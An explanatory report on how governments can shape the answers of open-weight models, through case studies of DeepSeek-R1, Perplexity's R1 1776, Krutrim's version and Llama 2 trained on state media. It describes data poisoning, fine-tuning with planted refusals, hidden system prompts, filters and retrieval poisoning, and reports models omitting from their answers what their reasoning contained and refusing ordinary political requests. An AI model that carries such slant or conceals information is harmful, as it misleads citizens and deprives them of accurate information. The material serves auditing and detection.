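# Integrity of open-weight explanatory models that governments can fine-tune and redeploy

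## Open-weight explanatory models and who controls their answers

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. The weights are a very large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file has the working model. The developer, which trains and publishes the model, usually withholds the training data. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

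Governments have started to offer the public language models for help and explanation. In July 2026, South Korea opened bidding for a free chatbot and public-service agent for all 52 million citizens (Stan, 2026, *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*). An explanatory model is one that explains laws, institutions, history or policy to the public, and its deployer is the body that runs it and controls its settings. Governments also promote their own accounts of events, or state narratives, which may be true, false or selective. A government that deploys an open-weight model can use several technical means to work its narrative into the answers, while citizens see only the finished text.

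### How a service produces one answer

When someone asks a model "Who won the last election?", the answer depends first on the model's weights. During training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the weights until they predict each next fragment of a word well. The model produces an answer through a long series of such predictions. The developer controls the weights by choosing the training text. The weights contain information only up to a certain date. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed model (one whose weights its developer keeps private) from the US company Anthropic, reliable knowledge ends in January 2025, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026).

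After that process, a model only continues text, and might follow the question with three more questions. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, teaches it to answer. In the most common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the first model's weights to favor answers that the second model scores highly. For the election question, this training determines whether the model plainly gives a name, hedges, or politely refuses. Anthropic trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth, as it explains in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). With open weights, anyone with enough computing power can train the model further on other preferences.

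A deployer can also shape answers through the system prompt, a set of instructions that it places before every conversation and users usually don't see. Anthropic publishes its own, and the 9 November 2026 version for Haiku 4.5 correctly states that Donald Trump defeated Kamala Harris in 2024 and took office in January 2025. A deployer can thus supply an election result with two lines of text and no training. Anthropic's *System prompts* adds that these updates do not reach customers who rent the model through its programming interface, so what those customers' users get depends on what the customers write.

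By 9 November, however, 2024 was no longer "the last election", because the United States had held midterms six days earlier. Only retrieval, which fetches documents when a question is asked, can correct the outdated answer. Anthropic tested its search on more than 600 prompts about the midterms, and its models Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 triggered a search 92 and 95 percent of the time, respectively. The deployer decides where the search looks, and the people who wrote the pages it finds supply the wording.

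Last, an output filter, which is separate software, can block or replace the question or the answer. *Financial Times* journalists saw Yi-large, a closed Chinese model, give an answer critical of Xi Jinping before a refusal replaced it. In *Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Ball and Hackemann (2026) presume that a filter replaced the answer. The same kind of filter works just as well around an open-weight model.

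The service runs a model with weights θ on a system prompt *s*, retrieved documents *d* and a question *q*. It draws a text *y* from the probability distribution p_θ(*y* | *s*, *d*, *q*) and shows the user *f*(*y*), where *f* is the filter. A customer who rents a closed model typically sets *s* and some of *d*. Whoever runs downloaded weights sets *s*, *d* and *f*, and can change θ too.

### Renting a model and downloading one

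A company that rents out a model can monitor its customers and refuse to serve them. Anthropic forbids the use of Claude for deceptive political campaigns or misleading information about voting, and enforces the rule with automated detection and a team of investigators. A company can also withdraw the service, or be forced to. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), which also notes that the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days. The US government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. In the same month OpenAI limited the early release of a new model to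 the United States, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026) describes concern in Britain about over-reliance on American technology.

None of this can happen with downloaded weights. Krywko (2026) noted in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the release of Kimi K3's weights, announced by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, would let other organisations host and modify the model themselves. The model runs on the deployer's machines, so the developer receives no record of the conversations and cannot shut the model off. A licence can forbid a use, but it can be enforced only if someone discovers that use. A ministry that runs the model itself is therefore protected against a foreign shutdown, but its citizens lose an outside party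 that might have noticed what the ministry was doing.

Choosing an open-weight model over a closed one now sacrifices little quality. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. As of 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Raschka's chosen index. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that uses its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

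Price also favors open-weight models. Willison (2026) calculates in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model, when run on Moonshot's own servers, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. A ministry that runs the weights itself pays for hardware instead, and infrastructure cost is the difficulty that developers in Mozilla's survey name most often. Still, a public body that mainly needs clear explanations of statutes can easily defend choosing a model that is three months behind the best but that no foreign company can switch off. That model will often be Chinese. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight.

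### File integrity and answer integrity

Integrity can mean two things here. File integrity means that the weights in use are exactly those that a named party published. Anyone who has the file can check this by computing a short fingerprint from it and comparing that with the fingerprint the developer signed. Answer integrity means that the service's answers stay accurate and complete on matters where its deployer has an interest, and no calculation on the file can establish that.

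A signature covers only θ, so *s*, *d* and *f* can still be changed. A ministry could download a model, confirm the developer's signature and invite the press to check the fingerprint. Every check of the file would still pass if the ministry added one sentence to the system prompt asking for the ruling party's account of the vote.

Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" outputs he disagreed with from Grok, his company's closed model, and Grok later promoted claims of a white genocide in South Africa. Ball and Hackemann report that the shifts apparently came from changes to the system prompt. If so, a fingerprint of the weights would not have changed. System prompts work the same way on open-weight models.

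A signed, unaltered copy of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 can also give slanted answers, because it keeps any slant its developer trained into it. A team that retrains a foreign model on its own country's statutes deliberately breaks file integrity, but may well improve the answers.

### Four ways for an answer to fail

Refusal is the most visible failure. In 2024 Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, both closed, would not confirm that Joe Biden had won the 2020 US presidential election, as The Decoder reported; Google withheld results for elections anywhere in the world. Commercial caution is enough to explain this, so a refusal alone is weak evidence of state influence. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found a more suggestive pattern when it tested ten commercial models with seven kinds of request as a user in Australia. The models criticised the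 authorities in Chile or Japan far more readily than those in Cambodia or Saudi Arabia. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude would write a pamphlet against Trump but declined to write one against Thailand's king. The board could not determine why the models responded differently.

Omission means that the service leaves out something the reader needed. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty* describes an experiment in which the research lab Gazzetta found in November 2025 that DeepSeek's chatbot had more knowledge of Chinese labour organising than Gemini or ChatGPT but suppressed it more aggressively. "Suppressed" may cover open refusals as well as silent gaps, so this may not be purely a case of omission. It still shows that a service can leave out information its model has.

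Grok provides the false statement. After an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", it denied the Holocaust's death toll.

One-sided framing is harder to identify. University researchers asked ChatGPT, which is also closed, whether China is a democracy. It replied to the English question that China is not generally considered one, and to the Chinese question that this depends on the definition of democracy. Neither answer is exactly false, but they would give a reader different ideas of China.

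Asked the election question, the service might do any of the four. It might decline to discuss elections, name the winner but leave out that a court had barred the main rival, name the wrong person, or give the right result with only the winner's explanation of it. Readers can see a refusal, and a fact-checker can catch a wrong name. But an answer that relies on omission or framing can consist entirely of true sentences, so only a reader with a second source will notice the problem.

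### Where a government can stand

A government can control the developer. China's rules of August 2023 require generated content to align with "socialist core values", and Ball and Hackemann cite reports that the regulator has developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Chinese developers lead in open weights, so a foreign ministry that downloads one of their models may also import some effects of these rules. Developers in democracies can face government pressure too, and the same paper describes the Trump administration pressing American companies to drop instructions about diversity.

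A government can instead deploy a model itself, as with the government chatbot America.gov, and then it needs neither a law nor the developer's cooperation. Thailand's science agency went further and launched its own model, Pathumma. Freedom House researchers, writing in Just Security, expect systems built under government pressure to reflect Thai restrictions on speech, including those on criticism of the monarchy, but they offer no test of Pathumma's answers.

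A government that controls neither the model nor the service can still influence answers through the material it publishes. That material may enter the training data. Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann trace to the state's heavy influence on the available text. The material may also enter when a user asks a question. In retrieval poisoning, someone plants documents so that a search picks them up and the answer repeats them. This is deliberate, but the training-data cases may not be. The ChatGPT comparison found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, so censorship aimed at a domestic press may unintentionally bias foreign models.

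### Adaptation and misuse

Governments should make many of the changes they would make to a model. A model that explains Portuguese law, for example, should write European Portuguese and know Portuguese institutions. *Portugal Launches 'Amália,' an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the country launched such an open model for its language variety in July 2026. The Freedom House researchers agree that it is sensible to build systems that reflect local culture, but warn that governments can also use local culture to justify censorship. Pathumma's stated aim of understanding "Thai context and culture" would be consistent with either. Local law complicates things further, because societies disagree about where free speech ends and punishable hate speech begins. Ball and Hackemann concede that any judgement on such cases, even a scientific one, depends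 partly on the background of whoever makes it.

They therefore try to mark out only the clear cases. Control over a model's output counts as misuse, on their proposal, if it meets either of two criteria:

- it violates internationally recognised human rights, including the freedoms of expression and thought and access to information in the Universal Declaration of 1948;
- it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decisions nor contest them.

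The second criterion fits a company owner better than a ministry, which will say that it acts in the public interest. For governments, the first criterion matters most. A ban on naming the winner of an election is easy to judge by that criterion, but a habit of giving the government's explanation before others is harder to judge and probably more common in practice.

### Developers, fine-tuners and states

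Ball and Hackemann also compare the methods of control by what each demands and how deep it goes.

| | Filtering of pre-training data | Post-training, including fine-tuning | Control at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | the pre-training pipeline | the model's weights | the running service |
| Computing power | very high | moderate to high | negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | high | moderate to high | low to moderate |
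| Ease of change | moderate to difficult | moderate | easy |
| Depth | fundamental | persistent | superficial |

Choices about training data are called "fundamental" because a fact that was never in the data cannot appear in an answer unless later training or the prompt supplies it. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but others can reverse the change with more training or get around it. System prompts and filters do not change the weights, and a deployer can remove them in minutes. They are called "superficial" because of their effect on the model, but a citizen who reads a doctored answer cannot tell which column it came from. Retrieval also acts at run time and needs no access to the weights, but it has no column.

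The paper then focuses mainly on developers, arguing that downstream fine-tuners have very limited resources and reach few people, while a large developer's choices affect millions. That seems right for a hobbyist or a small campaign group.

A government may be the exception, partly by the paper's own account. Ball and Hackemann write that states have substantial computing power and can hire top talent, but typically lack the capability to develop models. Open weights supply that capability, so a state needs only what is in the two cheaper columns of the table. A government can also offer a model to its whole population, which few private fine-tuners could hope to do. South Korea's plan requires half the models to be domestic, though nothing in it suggests slanted answers.

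States can also remove alternatives by mandating approved models or prohibiting others, and some already control what citizens can reach online. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) reports that Vladimir Putin has tightened control over Russian internet providers so that state-approved websites stay available during shutdowns, and that Iran has restructured its services so that only a privileged few can reach global platforms. Ball and Hackemann mention, as an objection to their own thesis, that a government intent on censorship can simply ban foreign models. A ban complements a domestic explanatory model by removing the foreign models whose answers would have exposed its omissions.

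## DeepSeek-R1 in China, the United States and India

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Such models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and auditors can often read it. Within months there were several versions of R1 that handled political questions differently. The American company Perplexity retrained it to answer questions that the original avoided. In India, the private firm Ola Krutrim hosted a version that criticised China in detail but would not say who the prime minister was. DeepSeek replaced R1 in May with a stricter update. Outsiders could compare these versions with the original because its weights were public.

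### What the app blocks and what the weights hold

When early users asked DeepSeek's chatbot about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, it apologised and offered to talk about maths or coding. DeepSeek might have kept the subject out of the training data, trained the model to avoid it, or put a filter around the model. In *Auditing AI Bias*, Rager and Bau (2025) ruled out the first explanation by using the open weights to get the model to describe the protesters' demands, the declaration of martial law and a death toll estimated in the thousands.

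Many people attributed R1's censorship to the filter. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, recalls experts noting that R1 would discuss Tiananmen and Taiwan once it ran on an ordinary computer. But the full R1 is far too large for such a machine, and the China Media Project had to use a smaller version for its own local tests. DeepSeek had published six small models made by distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's outputs (about 800,000 of them in this case).

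The small distilled models censor far less than R1. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected questions on 96 subjects that Chinese censors had targeted, removed any that one of three other models flagged as unsafe, and kept the 10,030 English questions that R1 still censored. None of the six distilled models censored more than 0.3 percent of them. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model behind R1, censored 13.4 percent when the team ran it on Microsoft's cloud. People who found that their home copy of "R1" would answer any question had therefore probably tested one of the small models.

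The 10,030 questions don't measure how often R1 censors its answers, because the team selected questions that R1 censored. To measure this more fairly, the team generated 30 questions on each of the 96 subjects. R1 censored all 30 answers on 66 subjects, and it censored two-thirds even on the Great Leap Forward, one of the least affected. In the larger set of 10,030, only 2.7 percent of the censored answers were refusals, and the rest were stock statements favorable to China. Asked for the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 replied that Taiwan had been part of China's sacred territory since ancient times.

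R1 gives such answers even on machines that DeepSeek does not control. When the China Media Project queried the copy hosted by the American chipmaker Nvidia, the model answered that Taiwan's return to China "is an unstoppable historical trend that no force can prevent". *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also identifies a pattern of internal activity in R1 that the researchers associate with alignment to the Chinese government. They designed a test that strengthens or weakens the pattern while the model answers 30 neutrally worded questions. A filter in DeepSeek's app cannot explain either finding, so some of the behavior must be in the weights, and anyone who downloads them gets it too.

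### Reasoning that never reached the answer

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used R1's chain of thought to look for omissions. In February and March 2025, they asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each of 646 topics from an archive of articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. Twenty topics unrelated to China, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal, served as a baseline.

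Only 12 of the 646 topics (1.9 percent) produced no answer. Eight replies were blank, and four were the error message "Content Exists Risk", which came from DeepSeek's server and so suggests a filter outside the model. In another 72 cases (11.1 percent), the chain of thought discussed the topic, but the answer contained none of the topic's words. The baseline produced neither result. Particular events were missing from answers more often than general issues, and the most affected subjects were the legal system, politics and history.

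To find out what R1's answers left out, the team gave each chain of thought to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's text as the answer R1 should have given. On event topics, "transparency" was among the words that most often appeared in V3's text but not in R1's. On general issues, R1's answers used "innovation" and "enhance" more often than V3's text did. Both words are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. This comparison is weaker evidence than the 72 cases, because V3 may simply have repeated words from the chains of thought. The words most often missing from R1's answers included "comment", "dimension" and "objective", which are to be expected in notes on how to write a comment.

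The audit also does not show where the omissions arise. All the prompts went through DeepSeek's own API, so the weights, a hidden instruction or a filter could have shaped any answer. One of the audit's results also seems to conflict with *R1dacted*. Naseh and colleagues found that R1's censored answers came with an empty chain of thought, whereas Qiu and colleagues received a chain of thought for all but 12 topics. The two teams asked different questions and may also have run the model differently.

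### R1's developer among its peers

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, Pan and Xu compared DeepSeek with other developers. They put 145 questions on Chinese politics to four Chinese and five foreign models, some closed and some open-weight. The questions covered events censored on social media, issues in Human Rights Watch reports, and the subjects of Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

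In Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36 percent of the time. BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent, while no non-Chinese model exceeded 2.8 percent. DeepSeek had the highest rate of completely inaccurate answers, about 22 percent, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model identified Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

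Chinese models may refuse more often for innocent reasons. Chinese text contains less about censored events, and Chinese companies may have had weaker technology. If the text were the main cause, the language of the question should matter a great deal. Models did refuse more in Chinese than in English, but the difference was much smaller than that between Chinese and foreign models. If the technology were the main cause, Chinese models should also do badly on harmless questions, but the gap shrank considerably on the 30 less sensitive ones. Pan and Xu conclude that companies probably restrict political answers to comply with China's rules, though they stress that an observational study cannot prove it.

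The study identifies its DeepSeek model only as "DeepSeek, 2025", so the rates it reports may not be R1's. Pan and Xu also compiled the questions in June 2023, before any controversies about DeepSeek.

### The May 2025 update

DeepSeek released R1-0528, an update to R1, on 28 May 2025. Colville reports for the China Media Project that the earlier R1, when asked to list China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea, gave a detailed answer that leaned slightly toward the official view. The updated model's answer opened with the claim that China's sovereignty and maritime rights there were "well grounded in history and jurisprudence", then praised China's approach as peaceful and responsible.

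A larger test found the same change. SpeechMap, a non-profit project, put 50 China-sensitive questions to several Chinese models in three languages and used another AI model to classify the responses as complete, evasive or refused. In Chinese, V3 answered 26 of the 50 questions completely, the original R1 answered 15, and R1-0528 answered one. Most of R1-0528's other responses were evasive, often a short run of official slogans.

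In English, the update was slightly more open than its predecessor. A foreign ministry that tested only in English would have concluded that the model had improved. Answers also differed by language on subjects outside Chinese affairs. R1-0528 explained Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard University in English, but in Chinese it said only that China does not comment on the internal affairs of the United States. Territorial claims were more likely to appear in both languages. Even in English, both versions said that Arunachal Pradesh, a state that India administers, had been Chinese since ancient times.

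Colville suspects closer government involvement. DeepSeek's chief executive met China's premier in January and attended a symposium with Xi Jinping in February. By the end of that month, 72 local governments were adapting the company's model for their services. This timing is consistent with Colville's suspicion, but it is circumstantial evidence.

R1-0528 was an authentic release, so a fingerprint check on the file would have found nothing wrong. DeepSeek made it the default on its own platforms and API, which changed the answers customers received there. People running downloaded copies of the January weights on their own machines kept the old behavior until they replaced them.

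### Perplexity's R1 1776

Perplexity's retrained version, R1 1776, is named after the year of the US Declaration of Independence, and its weights are also free to download. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a report from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Perplexity built the training set. Experts listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity developed a classifier, a program that recognises text on those topics in several languages, and used it to pick out 40,000 prompts. It left out any that contained personal information. For each prompt it produced a factual answer with a chain of thought in R1's usual style, and it fine-tuned R1 on the pairs. The model card, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, names no source for the factual answers, although they determine which account of events the new model gives.

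Perplexity tested the original R1 and its retrained version, R1 1776, on about 1,000 prompts in several languages. Human and AI judges rated how far each model evaded the question or sanitised its answer. They counted about 85 percent of the original R1's answers as censored and none of R1 1776's. The retraining barely reduced the model's ability. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 80.96 to 79.8 percent.

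That 85 percent is far above the refusal rate in Pan and Xu's study, and even further above the 1.9 percent of topics on which R1 gave no answer in Qiu and colleagues' study. The studies used different questions and different definitions of censorship, and broader definitions tend to produce higher percentages.

| Test of the original R1 | Questions | What counts as censored | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
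| Qiu and colleagues | 646 topics, in Chinese | error or blank reply | 1.9% |
| Qiu and colleagues | the same topics | answer with none of the topic's words | 11.1% |
| Pan and Xu (model listed as "DeepSeek, 2025") | 145, in Chinese | refusal | about 36% |
| SpeechMap, as reported by the China Media Project | 50, in Chinese | refusal or evasion | 70% |
| Perplexity, as reported in *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* | about 1,000, several languages | judged censored | about 85% |

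An independent test supports part of Perplexity's claim. Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 English questions to R1 1776 and found no refusals or stock answers. However, where the team could also get substantive answers from the unaltered R1, it asked GPT-4.1 which model's answer was more factual, and GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's 58 percent of the time. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests and a co-author of the Charter 08 manifesto. GPT-4.1 judged both claims false. An AI judge can be wrong, but R1 1776 clearly did not always answer correctly.

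The result may also not hold once the model is quantised, which means storing its weights with less precision so that it needs less memory. Deployers often do this. Rager and Bau's later preprint, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), reports that quantising Perplexity's model significantly changed its behavior and undermined the claim that it was free of censorship. The model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists twelve quantised versions. A ministry that installs one of them on the basis of Perplexity's results is relying on tests of a different file.

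### Why framing survives when refusals go

In March 2025 the China Media Project asked R1 1776 in Chinese about Taiwanese identity. The model replied that Taiwan had been "an inalienable part of China since ancient times", much as the original would have. This single preliminary test suggests that the retraining worked less well in Chinese, even though Perplexity had included prompts in several languages. It does not contradict the clean result on 10,030 English questions.

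Developers on Hugging Face also offer "uncensored" copies of DeepSeek's models, which are supposed to answer without refusing. The China Media Project asked one of these, a smaller version of R1, in English how many Taiwanese people identify as Taiwanese. The answer was 50 to 60 percent, followed by advice to consider how the survey had worded its questions and whether military tension had swayed opinion. It also included the claim that many Taiwanese may still identify as Chinese because other countries consider Taiwan part of China. As a control, the researchers asked how many people in the United Kingdom identify as Scottish, and the model gave a percentage without caveats.

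Neither answer is a refusal, so a test that counts refusals would pass both. The slant is in the unequal treatment of two similar statistics. A reader who saw only the answer about Taiwan might take its caveats for good scholarship.

Refusals are also much easier to train away than framing. They use a few recognisable phrases, so a developer can find them and supply replacements. Framing depends on the choice of facts, their order and the sources the model relies on, and it can affect topics that nobody thinks of as forbidden. China, for example, allows discussion of the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake within limits. The project asked R1 in Chinese how many children had died in badly built schools in the earthquake. R1's chain of thought included an official estimate of about 5,000 and the fact that others disputed it, but its answer gave no number and praised the government's rescue effort. A training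 set that starts from a list of censored topics, as Perplexity's did, could easily miss a question like this.

Commercial retraining can also leave the framing in place. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) examined Chinese models that Japanese companies had retrained. They found that some still gave politically correct answers by Chinese standards, even though the companies had changed the weights and the files no longer matched the Chinese originals.

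### Krutrim, Yotta and the advisory of March 2024

India's technology minister announced on 30 January 2025 that the government would allow companies to host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. In February, Yotta, a young data-centre company, launched a chatbot called myShakti, which it promoted as India's first "sovereign" one. Ola Krutrim, the AI arm of India's largest ride-hailing company, then announced its version of DeepSeek in the middle of the month. The China Media Project tested both by hand, asking each question twice. It compared them with the original models, hosted on third-party platforms rather than DeepSeek's servers.

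Krutrim's version answered sensitive questions about China in detail. It replied, "I'm sorry, but I do not have a fully formed response," to any question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, including who he is. It also refused to discuss accusations against his government or India's fall in the press freedom rankings, although the original R1 answered such questions. Krutrim's version did better than the original on the disputed Himalayan border. It described the land as claimed and jointly occupied by both countries, while the original assigned all jointly claimed territory to China.

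Yotta's chatbot used a smaller DeepSeek model, which the company seems not to have changed. Its answers on China matched the control's. It described China's human rights record in Xinjiang as "one of significant achievement and progress", and when asked about declining press freedom in no particular country, it answered about China. On Demchok, part of the disputed border region, it sometimes repeated the Chinese claim and sometimes placed the area in Indian Ladakh. It also listed criticisms of Modi in full, including that his leadership was authoritarian. Indian users could therefore learn more about their own government from the unaltered Chinese model than from the version an Indian company had adapted.

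Colville attributes the difference to an advisory that India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued in March 2024. The ministry told AI developers to keep their systems free of bias and discrimination and to prevent them from undermining elections. It also referred developers to 2021 rules that ban online content threatening India's unity or sovereignty, and "patently false and untrue" information intended to mislead or harass. After the industry complained, the ministry's top official said the requirements applied to large platforms, not startups. They probably covered Krutrim, which belongs to a conglomerate, but not Yotta.

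This is plausible, but Krutrim V2, a model the company built itself, gave critical answers to the question about India's press freedom ranking that the company's R1 refused. If the advisory had forced the refusal, it should have applied to both models. The requirements also don't oblige anyone to conceal the prime minister's identity. A company worried about an unfamiliar foreign model might well have blocked everything related to the subject on its own initiative.

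Krutrim is a private firm, and the project presents no evidence that an official told it what to block. The evidence about its answers comes from a small set of manual tests in early 2025. These tests show that the service answered differently from the original R1, but not whether fine-tuning, a system prompt or a filter caused the difference.

### A test that would find the cause

An outsider would need the weights that Krutrim runs to tell whether refusals come from fine-tuning, a system prompt or a filter. The tester would load those weights and an unaltered copy of R1 with the same settings and no system prompt or filter. The tester would then ask both the same questions about Modi and other leaders, many times each because a model's answers vary. If only Krutrim's weights refused, fine-tuning would be the cause. If both answered normally, the tester would add Krutrim's system prompt,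 and any refusals that then appeared would come from the prompt. If there were still none, the cause would have to be a filter or other software around the model. A company can also combine methods, so refusals in the weights would not rule out a filter.

Without the weights, an outsider can only look for hints as to whether the refusals come from a filter or from fine-tuning. One test is to mention the name harmlessly, for example by asking how many letters "Modi" has. A crude keyword filter would block that too, while a model fine-tuned on political questions might answer it. The identical wording of the refusals suggests a filter but doesn't prove one, because fine-tuning can also produce it. In an experiment on a small Chinese open-weight model, Naseh and colleagues added ten Taiwan questions, all answered with the same one-line refusal, to 1,000 ordinary training examples. The model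 then censored 98.5 percent of new questions about Taiwan.

The same experiment shows that such a change takes little effort. When trained with 30 stock answers about Taiwan instead of refusals, the model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores stayed roughly the same. It also began censoring some subjects that the added examples had not mentioned. R1 is many times larger than the model in this experiment, so the numbers may not apply to it. Still, Krutrim may not have needed a large research team to produce the answers that the China Media Project saw.

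### Chinese open models since R1

R1 is now nearly two years old, and not all newer Chinese models behave as it does. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), published in September, is the most careful comparison. Like the Taiwan and Scotland questions, it changes the country and keeps everything else the same. The team wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. They gave the requests to DeepSeek, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.8 Max and Doubao, which is closed.

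In English, the four models together refused 86 percent of requests set in China, 24 percent of those set in other countries and 28.5 percent of those set in invented places. Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the request was set in China instead, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. American models in the study were also more cautious about China, refusing 23 percent of requests set there and none of those set in other countries.

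The models refused most when a request involved organising other people, even in support of the government. Most of the requests concern political action more than explanation. The closest to what an explanatory service would handle are those that only criticised a government, and the Chinese models refused 42 percent of them. Three of the four could reliably tell such criticism from an attempt to organise people when the researchers asked them to classify it, so the refusals were not due to a lack of understanding.

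In Chinese, the gap between domestic and foreign requests was much smaller, but 23 percent of political answers deflected the request without refusing it, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting only refusals would again make the models look more open than they are. Liu and colleagues found only weak evidence that Chinese models are especially strict about politics compared with other sensitive subjects. The difference was not statistically significant and disappeared when they left out two American models. They also counted blocks by a provider's own filter as refusals, so the figures describe the providers' services and may overstate how often a downloaded copy would refuse.

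Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting given claims. All the Chinese models except GLM 5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, complied 55 to 78 percentage points less often when a claim was factual but critical of China than when it was political but harmless. Writing a post is a different task from explaining an event, but GLM 5.2's result is a reason not to judge a model by its country of origin alone.

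Official testing has become less informative about censorship. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, included censorship in its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025. It found that they repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 percent of the Party talking points in the test, roughly the same as for R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. The figure was 7 percent in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. The US government has an interest in how Chinese models look, but the difference between languages matches SpeechMap's finding that R1-0528 was far more open in English.

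The centre's 2026 reports have a narrower scope. Its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers ability and cost, and its assessment of GLM-5.2 covers capabilities, security and safeguards. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about reports that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that the centre had tested R1 within a week of its release, but that those earlier results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

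None of these evaluations covers Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in December 2026. A government that wants to know how the model answers questions about China or about the government itself would have to test it in each language its citizens use.

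## Llama 2 and Gemma 3: how training shifts a model's view of governments

DeepSeek's models favor the Chinese government, which is unsurprising because the company works under Chinese law. A model built elsewhere can acquire the same preference from its training text. Waight, Yang and colleagues continued training an American open-weight model on Chinese state news (*State media control influences large language models*, *Nature*, May 2026). After a run that needs only minutes of computing, almost 80 percent of its answers about China were more favorable to the government than the original model's. A government could do this deliberately. But an audit of Ukrainian and Russian versions of another open-weight model found a month later that training on a country's language does not reliably produce that country's politics.

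### The Llama 2 experiment

Waight and colleagues studied what happens when a model's training data contain more state media. Nobody outside OpenAI can change ChatGPT's training data, and training many large models from scratch costs too much, so they used continued pretraining, which trains a finished model further on plain documents. They chose Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters from the American company Meta. Its original training data included very little Chinese text, and so almost no Chinese state media.

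The team trained three copies of it on different Chinese texts:

- scripted news, meaning newspaper articles whose wording came from the central government;
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
- general web pages from CulturaX, a public collection of training data, excluding pages that overlapped with state media.

Training on any Chinese text might make a model friendlier to China, and the copy trained on web pages measures that effect. The copy trained on unscripted articles measures the effect of ordinary news coverage of similar subjects.

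Each copy trained for 1,000 steps on 64 examples at a time, or 64,000 examples in all. The team saved ten checkpoints, one every 100 steps. To reduce computation, they used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. They then fine-tuned every checkpoint to answer questions, using the same 6,706 instructions, most of them in English. The baseline was a Llama 2 that received only this question-answering fine-tuning.

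The researchers asked every checkpoint 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI, compared each answer with the baseline's answer to the same question and picked the one more favorable to China. If the extra training had no effect, GPT-4o would pick the checkpoint's answer about half the time.

All three kinds of text made the answers more favorable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. At the first checkpoint, after 6,400 examples, the copy trained on scripted news gave the more favorable answer in almost 80 percent of comparisons. With 144 questions, chance could move that figure by six or seven points either way. The paper plots the other nine checkpoints as a curve and gives no numbers for them in the text.

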